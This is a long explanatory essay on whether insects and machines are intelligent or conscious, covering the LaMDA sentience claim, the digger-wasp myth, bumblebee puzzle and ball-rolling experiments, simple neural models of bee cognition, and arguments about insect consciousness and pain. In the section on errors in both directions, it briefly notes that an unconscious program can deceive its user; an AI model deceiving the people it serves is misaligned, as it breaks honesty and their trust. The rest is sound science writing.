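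Intelligent behaviour may still be evidence of consciousness. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more likely the behaviour would be if the system were conscious than if it were not. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is conscious, which is odds of 1 to 9. If its behaviour is three times as likely from a conscious system as from an unconscious one, the odds become 3 to 9, or 25%. If the behaviour is equally likely either way, the chance stays at 10%, however impressive it is.

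A chatbot's descriptions of its feelings are weak evidence that it has any, because it learned from an enormous amount of writing by people who have feelings and would probably produce such descriptions either way. The philosopher Susan Schneider has suggested testing an AI that has never encountered human discussion of consciousness. If such a system began to wonder about its own experience, that would be harder to explain as imitation, although supporters of IIT would still look at its hardware.

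Chalmers weighed the evidence about language models in a similar way. According to *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025), he took into account that the models sometimes report being conscious, seem conscious to some users, converse well and have some general intelligence, but he thought none of this was strong evidence of consciousness yet. Models have become far more intelligent since, but nobody has learned whether intelligence comes with conscious experience in machines, so the gain is weaker evidence than it might seem.

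The same evidence is stronger in animals, because they do not learn to act hurt by reading what people wrote and they share an evolutionary history with us. Supporters of IIT also see a reason for intelligence and consciousness to go together in evolved creatures, since evolution may favour integrated brains as an efficient way to deal with a complicated world. Engineers are not under that pressure and can add more memory instead.

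### Errors in both directions

The more familiar mistake today is to infer feeling from intelligence. In 2022 a Google engineer announced that LaMDA, one of the company's language models, was sentient. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* recounts that he was impressed by its apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and itself. Google and most scientists rejected the claim. The engineer took fluent talk as a sign of experience even though he knew a good deal about how such systems work.

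People also make this mistake in reverse when they argue that a machine feels nothing and so cannot be intelligent. Jefferson came close to arguing this. Someone who reasons this way may underestimate what machines can do, because an unconscious program can win at chess, write working software or deceive its user.

People have long argued that something is too simple to feel. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborn babies using a drug that stopped them from moving but little or no pain relief. Many doctors believed that newborns' brains were too immature to feel pain, and they also feared that strong anaesthetics would be dangerous. In 1987, Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported a trial with premature babies who needed heart surgery. Babies given a strong painkiller had much smaller stress reactions and fewer complications than those who were not. Stress reactions do not prove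 pain, but after this trial doctors could no longer justify withholding pain relief by pointing to the babies' simplicity.

The number of neurons in a brain is no more reliable a guide to consciousness than intelligence is. The human cerebellum contains more neurons than the cortex, yet Marshall and colleagues note that it does not seem essential for consciousness. A small number of neurons might be enough for consciousness if they were connected in the right way, although nobody knows the minimum.

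Wrongly denying or attributing consciousness could do great harm. Marshall and colleagues warn that denying it to conscious machines would create "a new class of sentient slaves", while attributing it to machines that feel nothing would divert limited resources to them. The potential harm is just as large for insects, because people kill them in enormous numbers.

Comparing machines with insects can lead to two opposite errors about consciousness. Suppose a small program controls a robot's legs as well as a fly controls its own. One person may infer that the program has a fly's feelings, if flies have any. Another may infer that the fly has none, because a small program can do the same job. Neither conclusion follows, because the comparison measured only walking.

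## What can insects do, and what explains it?

In the decades when people began comparing machines with insects, many cognitive scientists based their idea of an insect on a story about a digger wasp. A female of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside as if to inspect the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and goes in to inspect again. In 1963 Dean Wooldridge, an engineer turned science writer, wrote that this had once happened forty times in a row, and that the wasp never thought of pulling the cricket straight in.

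Wooldridge thought the wasp resembled a computer running a stored subroutine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett retold the story for thirty years, and Rodney Brooks, who built the walking robot Genghis, also repeated it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that seems intelligent but is mechanical. Anyone who thinks of insects this way will find it easy to believe that a robot with a few fixed routines is as intelligent as they are.

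Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who saw one wasp repeat her check forty times. But Fabre also tried the test on a second colony of the same species. Those wasps stopped checking, some after two or three attempts, and dragged their crickets straight in. Wooldridge's likely source was a popular biology book of 1931, which described an American wasp that stopped repeating the check in the same paragraph as Fabre's forty trials. Wooldridge left out that wasp and Fabre's name, so readers could not easily check the story. George and Elizabeth Peckham, Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner and Jane Brockmann tried the test on wild digger wasps, with mixed results.

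| Who ran the test | What the wasps did |
|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | One repeated the check 40 times; many in another colony soon stopped |
| The Peckhams, about 1900 | One wasp, tested on three days, stopped after 4, 4 and 7 repeats |
| Baerends, 1941 | Up to 20 repeats, then stopped |
| Teschner, 1959 | 3 or 4 repeats at most in one species, up to 20 in another |
| Brockmann, 1985 | Of 31 wasps, 12 repeated the check all 15 times, 10 broke out, and 9 gave up or did not finish |

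Some wasps do get stuck, including 12 of the 22 in Brockmann's study that either completed the series or broke out of it. But there may be good reasons to repeat the check. Teschner noticed that some wasps use the trip inside to turn round so that they can grip the prey, and Brockmann thought that prey pulled in without this preparation could easily jam in the tunnel. Similarly, it isn't stupid for a driver to check the mirror again each time something interrupts her pulling out, even if an experimenter could make it look stupid by interrupting her repeatedly.

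The same wasps also do things that don't fit the story. Baerends studied a species that looks after several nests at once, each with a larva at a different stage. The wasp visits a nest, inspects the larva and the remaining caterpillars, and brings more food or less depending on what she finds. Baerends changed the contents of artificial nests and showed that one visit could affect how much she brought for the rest of that day and even the next. The study became a classic of animal behaviour research, but never as well known among cognitive scientists as the wasp in the loop.

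The old view of insects persists among the public. The blog post *Respect the intelligence of all living things!* quotes the Finnish behavioural ecologist Olli Loukola as saying that most people think insects are "reflex-based machines" and that some do not realise insects have brains.

### A million species, and mostly two kinds of bee

No single species can represent all insects. The parasitic wasp *Megaphragma* is about a fifth of a millimetre long and has around 7,400 neurons. A fruit fly has about 140,000 and a honeybee about a million. Insects also live in very different ways. Many adult mayflies never eat and die within a day or so, while a dragonfly catches other insects in mid-air. A worker honeybee has to find flowers miles from home, learn which ones are worth visiting, and move on when their nectar runs out.

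Nearly all the most impressive results come from honeybees and bumblebees, partly because they are easy to train. Giurfa (2025) describes the usual method in *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains*. An experimenter marks a bee with a spot of paint and gives her sugar solution at the test site until she returns by herself. Because she carries the sugar home to the colony, she soon comes back for more, and the experimenter can test her dozens of times. A fly that has eaten enough has no reason to return. Bees may well be cleverer than most insects, since foraging rewards learning, but it is hard to know how much cleverer because researchers have tested other species far less.

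Bees of the same species also differ from one another. *Bumble bees that follow a stricter routine innovate less*, a 2026 study of the common North American bumblebee *Bombus impatiens*, found that the individuals with the most regular foraging habits were the least likely to solve a new problem.

### What bees can learn

Karl von Frisch discovered that honeybees tell nestmates where food is by dancing, but in 1962 he wrote that a bee's brain "is the size of a grass seed and is not made for thinking."

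The simplest learning that researchers study in bees would not have changed his mind. They strap a bee into a small tube, puff an odour at her and touch her antennae with sugar solution, which makes her stick out her tongue. After one or a few pairings, she sticks it out at the odour alone. Researchers know a good deal about how this happens. A neuron called VUMmx1 responds to sugar and branches into the parts of the brain that process odours. When an experimenter stimulated this neuron just after an odour, without giving any sugar, the bee learned the odour as if she had been fed.

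In a harder task, negative patterning, a bee gets sugar after odour A and after odour B, but nothing when A and B come together. She cannot solve this by adding up a value for each odour. If A and B each had a value of +1, the mixture would have a value of +2, and she should respond to it most. She has to treat the mixture as a separate stimulus. Bees can do this, and according to Giurfa, experiments that interfere with brain activity show that they need their mushroom bodies, paired structures central to insect learning and memory.

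In 2001 Giurfa and colleagues tested whether bees could learn a rule and apply it to things they had never been rewarded for choosing. A bee flew past a sample, such as a blue disc, into a Y-shaped maze with blue on one arm and yellow on the other. The sugar was always behind the colour that matched the sample. The sample kept changing, so preferring one colour didn't help. Once the bees had learned the task, the experimenters replaced the colours with vertical and horizontal black-and-white stripes. The bees still chose the match roughly 70 to 75% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Bees trained on stripes or odours could also apply the rule to colours. Other bees learned the opposite rule and chose whatever differed from the sample.

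The switch makes the experiment interesting because a bee that had only memorised which colours were rewarded would have had no basis for choosing when the stripes appeared.

Scarlett Howard and colleagues used a similar approach with numbers in 2018. They trained some honeybees to fly to whichever of two cards showed fewer shapes, and others to whichever showed more. Then they offered a blank card, which neither group had seen in training. The bees that had learned "fewer" chose it over cards with shapes about two-thirds of the time. The bees that had learned "more" avoided it, so the first group wasn't choosing it just because blank cards are attractive. The first group also chose the blank card more often when the other card had many shapes than when it had only one. Children and monkeys show the same pattern when they compare numbers, and the researchers concluded that the bees placed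 zero at the bottom of the number line.

### Puzzles

Bees also learn from one another. Scientific American's *Bumblebees use tools to solve complex problems* mentions a 2016 study in which bumblebees learned to pull a string to get an artificial flower out from under a cover, and other bees learned it from them. Michigan Public's *Can insects have culture?* (2023) describes a later study in which bumblebees learned from a trained bee how to open a puzzle box. The box opened in two ways, and learners mostly stuck with the way they had seen.

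A few bees invented those tricks on their own. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues tested bees on a puzzle box that seemed too hard for any bee to solve alone. To reach the sugar, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way, which brought no reward, and then push a red tab to turn the lid. In colonies without a demonstrator, no bee opened a box in up to 24 days of access. The researchers could train demonstrators only by temporarily rewarding the first step. But when they put untrained bees in with these demonstrators, 5 of 15 learned the whole sequence without ever getting a reward for the first step.

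The bee study and a chimpanzee study published at about the same time are evidence against the common view that only humans can learn from others what they could not have worked out for themselves. The ecologist Alex Thornton, quoted by The Optimist Daily (2024), thought the two together cast "serious doubt on this supposed human exceptionalism." The bee result is less dramatic than that sounds, because human trainers invented the solution and a third of the learners copied it. Bee learning would be more like human culture if bees added steps of their own over the generations, which nobody has yet seen.

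### The bees that moved a ball

The most discussed experiment so far adapts a chimpanzee test for bees. More than a century ago, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler hung a banana out of a chimpanzee's reach, and the chimpanzee stacked boxes and climbed them to get it. Birds and elephants have since solved similar problems, according to Michigan Public's *Bumblebees have tiny brains but they can solve problems like chimps* (2026). In June 2026, Akshaye Bhambore, Loukola and four colleagues reported in *Science* that bumblebees can also solve such problems (University of Oulu's *Bumble bees show spontaneous problem-solving in study published in Science*, 2026).

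Prisco's *Bumblebees show advanced problem-solving skills in new experiment* describes the set-up. The arena was 10 centimetres wide and 3.2 centimetres high, so a bee could walk in it but not fly. The bees first learned that a blue "flower" on the floor held sugar, and got used to a foam ball. Then the researchers put the ball on top of the flower, and the bees pushed it off to get the sugar. For the test, the flower was on the ceiling, above one of four pits in the floor. To reach it, a bee had to roll the ball into that pit and climb on top. Each bee had one test of up to fifteen minutes, and 75% succeeded.

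A bee might do this by accident, pushing the ball around until it fell into the right pit. She might also push it towards the blue because she could see the blue getting nearer. *Data and code for: Spontaneous problem-solving in bumblebees* (2026) describes several controls the researchers ran for these possibilities.

- Two other groups took the basic test. One had met the flower but not the ball, and the other had met neither. Neither group solved it.
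- A barrier stood between the ball and the flower, so that a bee could not see the flower from where she started to push.
- Several barriers divided the arena, and the bee had to get the ball through one compartment after another. A comparison group had the same arena with no flower in it, to check whether bees would move the ball that far anyway.
- The arena had two compartments that were hidden from the ball's starting point. The bee had seen earlier which one held the flower, and the researchers recorded which one she pushed the ball into.

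Bees still did well when they could not see the flower. Smithsonian Magazine's *Bumblebees Can Solve Problems on the Fly* reports success in 16 of 22 cases with a wall in the way, and Michigan Public puts success with the flower hidden at about 80%. This is the best evidence in the study, because a bee that cannot see her goal has to remember where it is, at least while she pushes a ball there. The biologist Lars Chittka, who did not take part, compared it to noticing a dead light bulb, going to another room for a ladder and bringing it back to the right place.

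The bees had already learned that pushing the ball off a flower brought sugar, so reports that they had no training need some qualification. The comparison groups had not learned this. Loukola thinks the early experience mattered because it removed the bees' fear of a strange object. But the groups that failed were neither familiar with the ball nor practised at pushing it, so the comparison does not show which of the two made the difference. Testing a group that had lived with a ball glued to the floor would help to separate the effects of familiarity and practice.

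In 1984, the psychologist Robert Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons two separate skills: pushing a box towards a spot on the floor, and climbing on a box to peck a toy banana. Then they hung the banana out of reach with the box some distance away. The pigeons looked from one to the other, pushed the box under the banana, climbed up and pecked. Although this looked like insight, it depended on which skills each bird had already learned. Birds that had learned to push without aiming at anything pushed the box about aimlessly.

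The bees had less relevant training than Epstein's pigeons. Nobody had rewarded them for pushing a ball towards anything. In training they pushed it away from the flower, and in the test they had to push it towards the flower. So the training doesn't explain the direction, which is the hard part, though it may explain why they pushed at all.

A simpler explanation than foreseeing that the ball will serve as a step is that the bee may remember where the flower is, head for it, and push the ball along because pushing balls has been rewarded before. Bumblebees also roll balls without a reward, apparently for fun. Once the ball is in the pit, walking over it brings her within reach of the sugar. Researchers could test whether she knows what the ball is for by offering her a choice between objects that would work as a step and objects that would not. Bhambore told Scientific American that this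 is one of the next experiments. According to Prisco, Loukola thinks that bees could learn to push the ball off the flower without understanding anything, but that the ceiling test required them to "kind of understand the physics of the task".

A few bees ignored the ball and tried to drink while hanging from the ceiling. This was arguably a better solution than using the ball, but the researchers could not count it as a success.

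### Finding the way and staying in the air

Experiments like these attract attention because the tasks resemble things people find hard. Insects also do things that people barely notice, and engineers have found some of these much harder to copy.

A foraging ant wanders until it finds food and then walks home in nearly a straight line. To do this, it has to add up the direction and length of every stretch of the journey. If it goes 3 metres east and then 4 metres north, home is 5 metres away, roughly to the south-west. Desert ants judge direction mainly by the sky. In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger and colleagues tested how the ants measure distance. They let ants walk 10 metres to a feeder, then glued stilts of pig bristle to some ants' legs and shortened the legs of others. On the way back, the ants on stilts began searching for the nest after about 15 metres, and those with shortened legs after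 about 6. Both groups had taken the right number of steps for the journey, but their altered legs had changed the length of each step.

Honeybees measure distance by how much scenery goes past. When Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues made bees fly 6 metres through a narrow tunnel with patterned walls, the bees saw so much apparent movement that they danced to direct their nestmates to fly roughly 200 metres. The same method works over kilometres outdoors, where this error does not arise.

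Flying also requires constant control. A fruit fly beats its wings about 200 times a second and can turn away from a threat within a few beats. Part of this control is reflex, but insects can add learning to it. Jeschke, Stahlsmeier and colleagues (2026), in *Bees exhibit behavioural flexibility to learned visual cues*, flew bumblebees through a tunnel with a transparent barrier on one side. A panel of lights changed colour as soon as a bee hit the barrier. After the barrier was removed, the colour shown before the collision was enough to make bees avoid the barrier's former side in 81% of choices. The bees had learned to use that colour as a warning and changed the flight path their reflexes would otherwise have set.

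Every flying insect has some version of this control, including species that nobody has seen solve a puzzle. How much it counts as intelligence depends on whether the definition includes inborn skills.

### Simpler explanations

Sceptics have often found ways a bee could pass these tests without grasping the idea that each test seems to require.

In tests of whether bees understand number, a careful experimenter will shrink the shapes as their number goes up, so that cards with more shapes don't also have more black ink. But this gives the cards with more shapes a greater total length of edge. A 4-centimetre black square has an area of 16 square centimetres and an outline of 16 centimetres. Four 2-centimetre squares have the same total area, but their outlines add up to 32 centimetres. A bee that learned to go where there is less edge would choose the card with fewer shapes, and would choose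 a blank card over any other because it has no edges. She would also find it easier to tell a blank card from one with six shapes than from one with a single shape. She could therefore reproduce the main results on zero without any notion of number.

HaDi MaBouDi and colleagues reported in 2021 that bees trained on a typical number task had solved it without using number. Further tests, which set number against cues like edge length, showed that the bees had learned the other cues. This doesn't prove that bees never use number, since an animal will usually learn whichever cue is easiest. But an experiment has to rule out every such cue, and there are many, before its result can count as evidence of counting.

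The same caution applies to Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Flexible abstract rhythm perception in bumble bees* (2026), which reports that bumblebees recognise rhythms. People recognise a tune played faster because the relative lengths of the notes stay the same. A bee might instead tell two rhythms apart by a single detail, such as the length of one flash or gap. Researchers could test this by speeding up or slowing down the whole pattern.

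In other cases bees seem to use the right information but process it very simply. Vera Vasas and Chittka showed in 2019 that a simulated network of four neurons could judge small quantities. The simulation copied how a bee flies close to a pattern and inspects its parts one after another, so the network never had to take in the whole pattern at once. Each item that passed changed the brightness, and the network only had to keep a running total of the changes. Real bumblebees do seem to go through the items one by one.

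A similar mechanism may explain how bees learn "same" and "different". In a 2018 model by Alex Cope and colleagues, cells in the mushroom bodies respond more weakly to something the bee has just seen. When the bee reaches the fork in the maze, the side that matches the sample therefore produces less activity. The bee can learn to choose the side with less activity without any further concept of sameness, and this rule works just as well for stripes as for colours.

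*A neuromorphic model of active vision* examines pattern recognition with a simulated bee that flies past an image and takes in five overlapping patches one after another. The information ends up in 50 cells, each of which comes to respond to a bar at a particular angle moving across the view. The cells develop these responses through exposure to pictures of flowers and natural scenes, without reward. The model then learns to tell a plus sign from a multiplication sign, with 100 training exposures to each.

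The visual part of the model has 5,625 light detectors followed by layers of 625, 250 and 50 cells, and the learning happens afterwards in a simulated mushroom body. That makes over 6,500 units for one eye and one kind of task, though people sometimes describe this as recognition with a few dozen cells, which counts only the last visual layer. The total is still tiny for what the model does, but the model leaves out more than half of the bee's problem, because it doesn't have to fly, find the card or decide that the card is worth looking at. The journal's editors also noted that deliberate simplifications somewhat limit how biologically realistic it is.

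### Does a simple mechanism make an ability less intelligent?

To many people, a bee no longer seems to be counting once they know that it does so by adding up flickers. The wasp story likewise made the wasp seem less intelligent to readers. In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan turned this feeling into a rule that one should never explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one will do.

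Morgan's rule is good advice about what to believe. If edge length explains a bee's choices, nobody should conclude that she understands zero. But a mechanism can be simple and still keep track of number. A person who counts coins by moving them one at a time from one pile to another is using a trick to make the job easier, but is still counting. Every human ability must also come down to cells that do simple things, so if having a simple mechanism ruled out intelligence, people would not be intelligent either.

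These models are more useful for working out where an ability fails. The four-neuron network can judge quantity only if it can inspect the items one at a time. It should fail if a card with five dots appears for a tenth of a second, whereas a person can often manage that for small numbers. The model of sameness predicts that a bee will be confused if she has just seen the wrong option. The narrower the conditions in which an ability works, the less it contributes to reaching goals "in a wide range of environments", as Legg and Hutter put it. An ability should count for less if it fails in other conditions, and a simple mechanism is only a hint that it might.

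The models also leave out how a bee learns which feature matters. Vasas and Chittka gave their network the right way of scanning and a connection from scanning to judging quantity. A real bee enters the maze without knowing whether number, sameness or the colour of a tab will matter. Within a few dozen visits, she finds the feature that predicts sugar and ignores the rest. Researchers could build a small circuit for each of these tasks, but a brain that can learn any of them as needed does more than those circuits combined. Nobody has fully modelled this ability yet, so how simple it is remains unknown.

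### Small changes to old circuits

If bees are more flexible than flies, something in their brains should explain it. In a commentary in *Science* in late 2026, Chittka and Stanley Heinze, who studies how insect brains handle navigation, asked what the minimal neural requirements for intelligence are. They defined intelligence as the ability to adapt to new situations by cognition "rather than instinct or trial and error". This strict definition excludes most of what insects do in the air.

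Nautilus' *The Small But Mighty Brains of Bumblebees* (2026) summarises their answer. Bumblebees have the same basic brain parts as other insects, but with some differences that could matter a lot:

- The mushroom bodies contain about 50 times as many Kenyon cells, the neurons that store associations, as a fruit fly's. Chittka and Heinze suggest that the extra complexity could have led to circuits like those of the hippocampus, the part of a mammal's brain that recalls a whole memory from a fragment.
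- There is additional wiring in the circuits for navigation, which may help a bee plan a route between several patches of flowers.
- A more elaborate system of chemical signals adjusts how circuits respond. This may let a bee act differently in two situations that are similar but not the same.

The idea is attractive partly because it requires little evolutionary change. A circuit that keeps track of the way home already stores the location of a place the insect can't see. Storing the location of a hidden flower while the insect pushes a ball would not be a large further step, although it is a guess that bees use that circuit for the task. Adding more cells of an existing type is also easier than evolving a new type.

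The evidence comes mostly from comparing species, and bees differ from fruit flies in body size, diet, lifespan and social life as well as in their brains. Nobody has shown that a bumblebee with part of this extra circuitry switched off can still fly and feed but can no longer solve the ball problem. Researchers have done this kind of experiment for negative patterning, and the ability disappeared when they interfered with the mushroom bodies. Cockroaches have about as many Kenyon cells as bees, so they should do well on tests like these if the number of cells is what matters, but hardly anyone has tested them.

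Chittka and Heinze leave open whether bees' abilities come from new wiring or from a gradual increase in the power of existing wiring. Either explanation would fit Loukola's remark that the number of neurons does not correlate with cognitive ability. That remark is too strong if the 50-fold difference in Kenyon cells matters, but it is a fair warning against judging a brain by its total number of neurons.

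### How the benchmark has moved

When Moravec wrote in 1988 that the best machines had minds like those of insects, no one had shown that a bee could learn "same" and "different", learn an unrewarded step from another bee, or move an object to stand on. Bees could presumably do all these things at the time. So Moravec was comparing machines with what people then knew about insects, and that knowledge has since grown without any change in the insects. Even Loukola, a specialist, has raised his estimate of the limit on what bees can do, according to Michigan Public.

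The level will probably rise further. A bee's success in an experiment shows that bees can do at least that much, but a failure may only mean that the experimenter chose a bad test, used the wrong reward or did not wait long enough. The level can also fall, as it did for anyone who accepted the result on zero and then learned about edge length. Journals are also more willing to publish studies in which bees solve a puzzle than studies in which they fail, so published results may make bees look somewhat better than they are.

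Anyone using the benchmark also has to choose an insect. A machine that matches a fruit fly may be nowhere near matching a bumblebee, and nobody knows how either compares with most of the other million species. They also have to decide whether "insect level" means what a typical member of the species can do or what some members can do. In Bridges's experiment, 10 of the 15 learners never opened the box, even with a teacher, so opening it is above the level of a typical bee, though some bees can do it.

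The choice of task matters at least as much. The early robots were compared to insects because they could walk, follow a trail or get past obstacles, but a benchmark made of those tasks would not measure learning. One based on the ball puzzle would leave out flight, which is what a fly does best. A program could also be built to pass the ball test and do nothing else, just as Vasas and Chittka built a network that only judges quantity. It would match 75% of bumblebees on that test, but it could not fly home, which even a bee that has never seen a ball can do.

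## Are insects conscious?

A bumblebee that rolls a ball under a flower and climbs on the ball has solved a problem, but that does not tell us whether the bee experiences anything. Scientists have argued about whether insects do for more than a century. Those who think insects may be conscious usually mean that they may have very basic experiences, such as seeing blue or feeling hungry, without reflecting on them.

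### The argument from the midbrain

In *What insects can tell us about the origins of consciousness* (2016), Andrew Barron, who studies honeybees, and Colin Klein, a philosopher, based their case on how brains are organised. Their argument has four steps.

1. In people, the capacity to be conscious at all depends on the midbrain and other old structures beneath the cortex. Damage there can end consciousness, while people can lose large areas of cortex and stay conscious.
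2. These structures combine what the senses detect, what the body needs and how it is moving into one model of the body in space. The model gives the animal a point of view, and having one is enough for basic experience.
3. The insect brain does the same job with different parts, mainly the central complex, which keeps track of the direction the insect is facing.
4. So insects probably have basic experience too.

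The model has to separate the animal's own movements from changes in the world. When a fly turns left, the whole scene slides to the right across its eyes. Its brain uses a copy of the turning command to predict this motion and cancel it out, so whatever still seems to move is probably moving. Barron and Klein think this is a simple form of the distinction between self and world. They suggest that experience began in the Cambrian period, about half a billion years ago, because the structures are ancient in both insects and vertebrates.

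Smithsonian Magazine's *Do Insects Have Consciousness?* describes how the jewel wasp injects venom into a cockroach's central complex. The cockroach can still walk but no longer starts walking on its own, and the wasp leads it away by an antenna to feed to her young. This shows that the central complex helps an insect start to act, but it can't show whether the cockroach had experiences that the venom took away.

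Birch (2022) explains in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that this is an argument from analogy backed by a theory about people. Barron and Klein took the theory from the neuroscientist Björn Merker, and critics have mostly attacked that theory. Hill (2016) objects in *Insects* that if damage to the midbrain ends consciousness, this shows only that people need a midbrain to be conscious, not that a midbrain is enough.

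Merker argued that the midbrain is enough for consciousness, pointing to children with almost no cortex who follow objects with their eyes and seem to express emotions. Hill replies that people with blindsight can also follow objects they say they cannot see, and that a smile may be an automatic signal that makes parents care for a child. He is right that such behaviour is weak evidence, but it does not follow that the children feel nothing. Doctors made that mistake with newborn babies. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* goes further than Hill. It argues that people cannot have experiences without a cortex, and calls this the consensus in neuroscience.

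In *Insect consciousness*, Klein and Barron (2016) replied to nineteen commentaries on their work. They distinguished the capacity for experience from its content. For example, a person who loses sight through damage to the visual cortex still has other experiences. They also cited a study of people waking from anaesthesia, in which consciousness returned when there was very little activity in the cortex. Some activity remained, however, so the study does not rule out a role for the cortex. Klein and Barron accepted that the existing evidence could not settle the dispute.

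They added that an animal that has lost its cortex is different from one that never had one. Perhaps the mammalian cortex took over a job that older structures once did alone, and still do in insects. That is possible, but it would weaken their own argument, because if people now need a cortex to be conscious, studying people can't show that midbrain-like structures are enough.

### Robots that model their own bodies

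In *No proof for subjective experience in insects* (2016), Cruse and Schilling discussed a program they had built, reaCog, that seemed to meet Barron and Klein's conditions. Like Brooks's program for Genghis, reaCog controls a six-legged robot, but it also has an internal model of the robot's whole body, which it can use to plan ahead and invent new movements. By Barron and Klein's reasoning, it should have experiences. Cruse and Schilling thought it had a degree of access consciousness, since information was available to guide what it did, but they saw no grounds for saying it felt anything.

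They also doubted that insects have a unified model. Ants and bees can find their way using separate memories, such as the direction of a feeding place and the look of its surroundings, without combining them into a map. If insects lack a unified model, the robot meets the conditions better than the ant does.

Klein and Barron have since developed their theory in a way that addresses the robots. *Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron, 2025) starts from the choices a foraging bee faces. She has to decide between nectar and pollen, watch for predators and save enough energy to get home. One flower may be good for sugar, useless for pollen and dangerous, and there may be no fixed way to combine these into a single score. Before she can compare her options, her brain has to put sights, smells, hunger and memories into a common form. Klein and Barron call whatever does this a "phenomenal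 interface", and think basic experience depends on it.

In their view, a machine that chooses between actions is not conscious unless it does so in the right way. A room-cleaning robot probably fails this condition, even if one can describe its movements and maps in the same words as a bee's. A nematode worm probably fails it too, because its drives seem to inhibit one another without being put into a common form.

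Under this answer, cleaning robots need not count as conscious. But Klein and Barron say the exact process is still unknown, so nobody can check whether a robot or a bee has it. They also acknowledge assuming from the start that some process of this kind is enough for experience. Their theory gives researchers something to look for in insect brains, but finding it would persuade only those who accept the assumption.

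### Eight signs of pain

Other researchers have tried to avoid depending on one theory by looking for many signs of pain and counting how many an animal shows. Pain is an unpleasant experience. Nociception is the detection of harmful things, such as heat or a cut, and it can happen without any experience. For example, a person who touches a hot pan starts to pull away before feeling the burn.

The usual list of signs comes from a review that the British government asked the philosopher Jonathan Birch to lead in 2020, according to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*. It led Parliament to include octopuses, crabs and their relatives in an animal welfare law in 2022, though not insects. The list has eight criteria:

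1. The animal has nociceptors, which are receptors that respond to harmful things.
2. Parts of its brain combine information from different senses.
3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those parts.
4. Painkillers, or similar chemicals in its own body, change how it responds to harm.
5. It weighs harm against reward and chooses flexibly.
6. It tends or guards the particular place where it is injured.
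7. It learns about harm in ways that go beyond simple conditioning.
8. When injured, it seeks out painkillers.

In *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) applied the list to six orders (major groups) of insects. They counted meeting six criteria as strong evidence of pain and meeting three or four as substantial evidence.

| Adult insects | Criteria met, out of 8 |
|---|---|
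| Flies and mosquitoes | 6 |
| Cockroaches and termites | 6 |
| Bees, wasps and ants | 4 |
| Butterflies and moths | 3 or 4 |
| Grasshoppers and crickets | 3 or 4 |
| Beetles | Fewer than 3 |

No insect clearly failed any criterion, so a low score in the table mostly means that nobody has done the experiments. The table therefore doesn't rank insects by how much they feel. Researchers have kept fruit flies and cockroaches in laboratories for generations, but few have looked for pain in beetles. An animal can still fail a criterion. The philosopher Elizabeth Irvine has argued that the nematode *C. elegans*, whose 302 neurons researchers have mapped, fails the second one.

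Some evidence seems to suggest that insects don't feel pain. In one experiment, injured honeybees drank no more of a morphine solution than uninjured bees did. Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023), in *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects’ welfare?*, reply that insects lack the receptors on which morphine works, which is a good reason to disregard the result. They are less convincing about reports that insects keep using an injured foot normally. They compare these insects to soldiers who keep fighting despite severe wounds, and note that nobody measured how hard the insects stepped. But if tending a wound is evidence of pain, as it is on their list, then ignoring a wound must be at least slight evidence against it.

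Researchers also disagree about whether insect brains combine information well enough to support consciousness. In people, pain involves a network that combines signals of harm with memory, emotion and thought. Insects process such signals largely in parallel in two brain regions, the mushroom bodies and the central complex, and sceptics see little evidence that these work together on pain as the human network does. Klein and Barron think the two regions do work together, at least when an insect turns towards something it has learned to like or away from something it has learned to avoid.

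### Hot feeders and sweet feeders

The best-known evidence on the fifth criterion comes from *Motivational trade-offs and modulation of nociception in bumblebees* (Gibbons, Versace and colleagues, 2022). The researchers let 41 bumblebees, one at a time, into an arena with four feeders. Two feeders of one colour always held a 40% sugar solution. The other two, in a second colour, held 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the bee's group. All the feeders started at room temperature, and then the researchers heated the first pair to 55 °C, which is hot enough to harm a bee.

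When all four feeders held 40% sugar, heating two of them reduced that pair's share of the bees' feeding visits from 50% to 30%. But the weaker the sugar in the cool feeders, the more willing the bees were to use the hot ones. A simple reflex to avoid heat would not depend on what the other feeders contained.

The bees seem to have chosen partly from memory. Bees cannot tell how strong unscented sugar water is without tasting it, yet these bees learned to pass over feeders without trying them. They landed without feeding an average of 2.45 times on their first trip and 1.09 times on their last. They must have been using the colours or positions of the feeders, so the brain was involved and not just nerves in the feet or mouth.

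The evidence is decent but not overwhelming. The bees also preferred sweeter food when nothing was hot, so the claim depends on whether the alternatives affected their choices more when there was heat to avoid. They did, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in 25. The researchers say such a trade-off is consistent with a capacity for pain but is "not a formal proof".

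### Moods, play and headless cockroaches

*The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence of feelings other than pain in insects. In one experiment, bumblebees learned that a blue target on the left had sugar water and a green target on the right did not. Researchers then showed them a turquoise target in the middle. Bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar flew to it faster than the others did, as if they were more optimistic. Bees that had just undergone a simulated predator attack were more cautious about ambiguous targets.

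*Do Insects Have Emotions?* suggests a simpler explanation, that a sip of sugar makes a bee keener to find more. Chittka and colleagues reply that motivation is a mental state too, so this replaces one emotion with another. That reply seems weak, because researchers can define motivation by how hard an animal works for food, without supposing that it feels anything. Chittka and colleagues also cite newer experiments that compared the explanations directly and still supported an emotion-like bias. Those experiments answer the objection better, although "emotion-like" describes what the state does, and a state could do all of that without being felt.

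Young bumblebees play with balls more than old ones, and some fruit flies repeatedly return to a miniature carousel. Male crickets that keep losing fights become subdued for a long time, but drugs that affect serotonin, a chemical involved in human mood, make them more resilient. It is hard not to imagine that the bees and flies are enjoying themselves and that the crickets are miserable.

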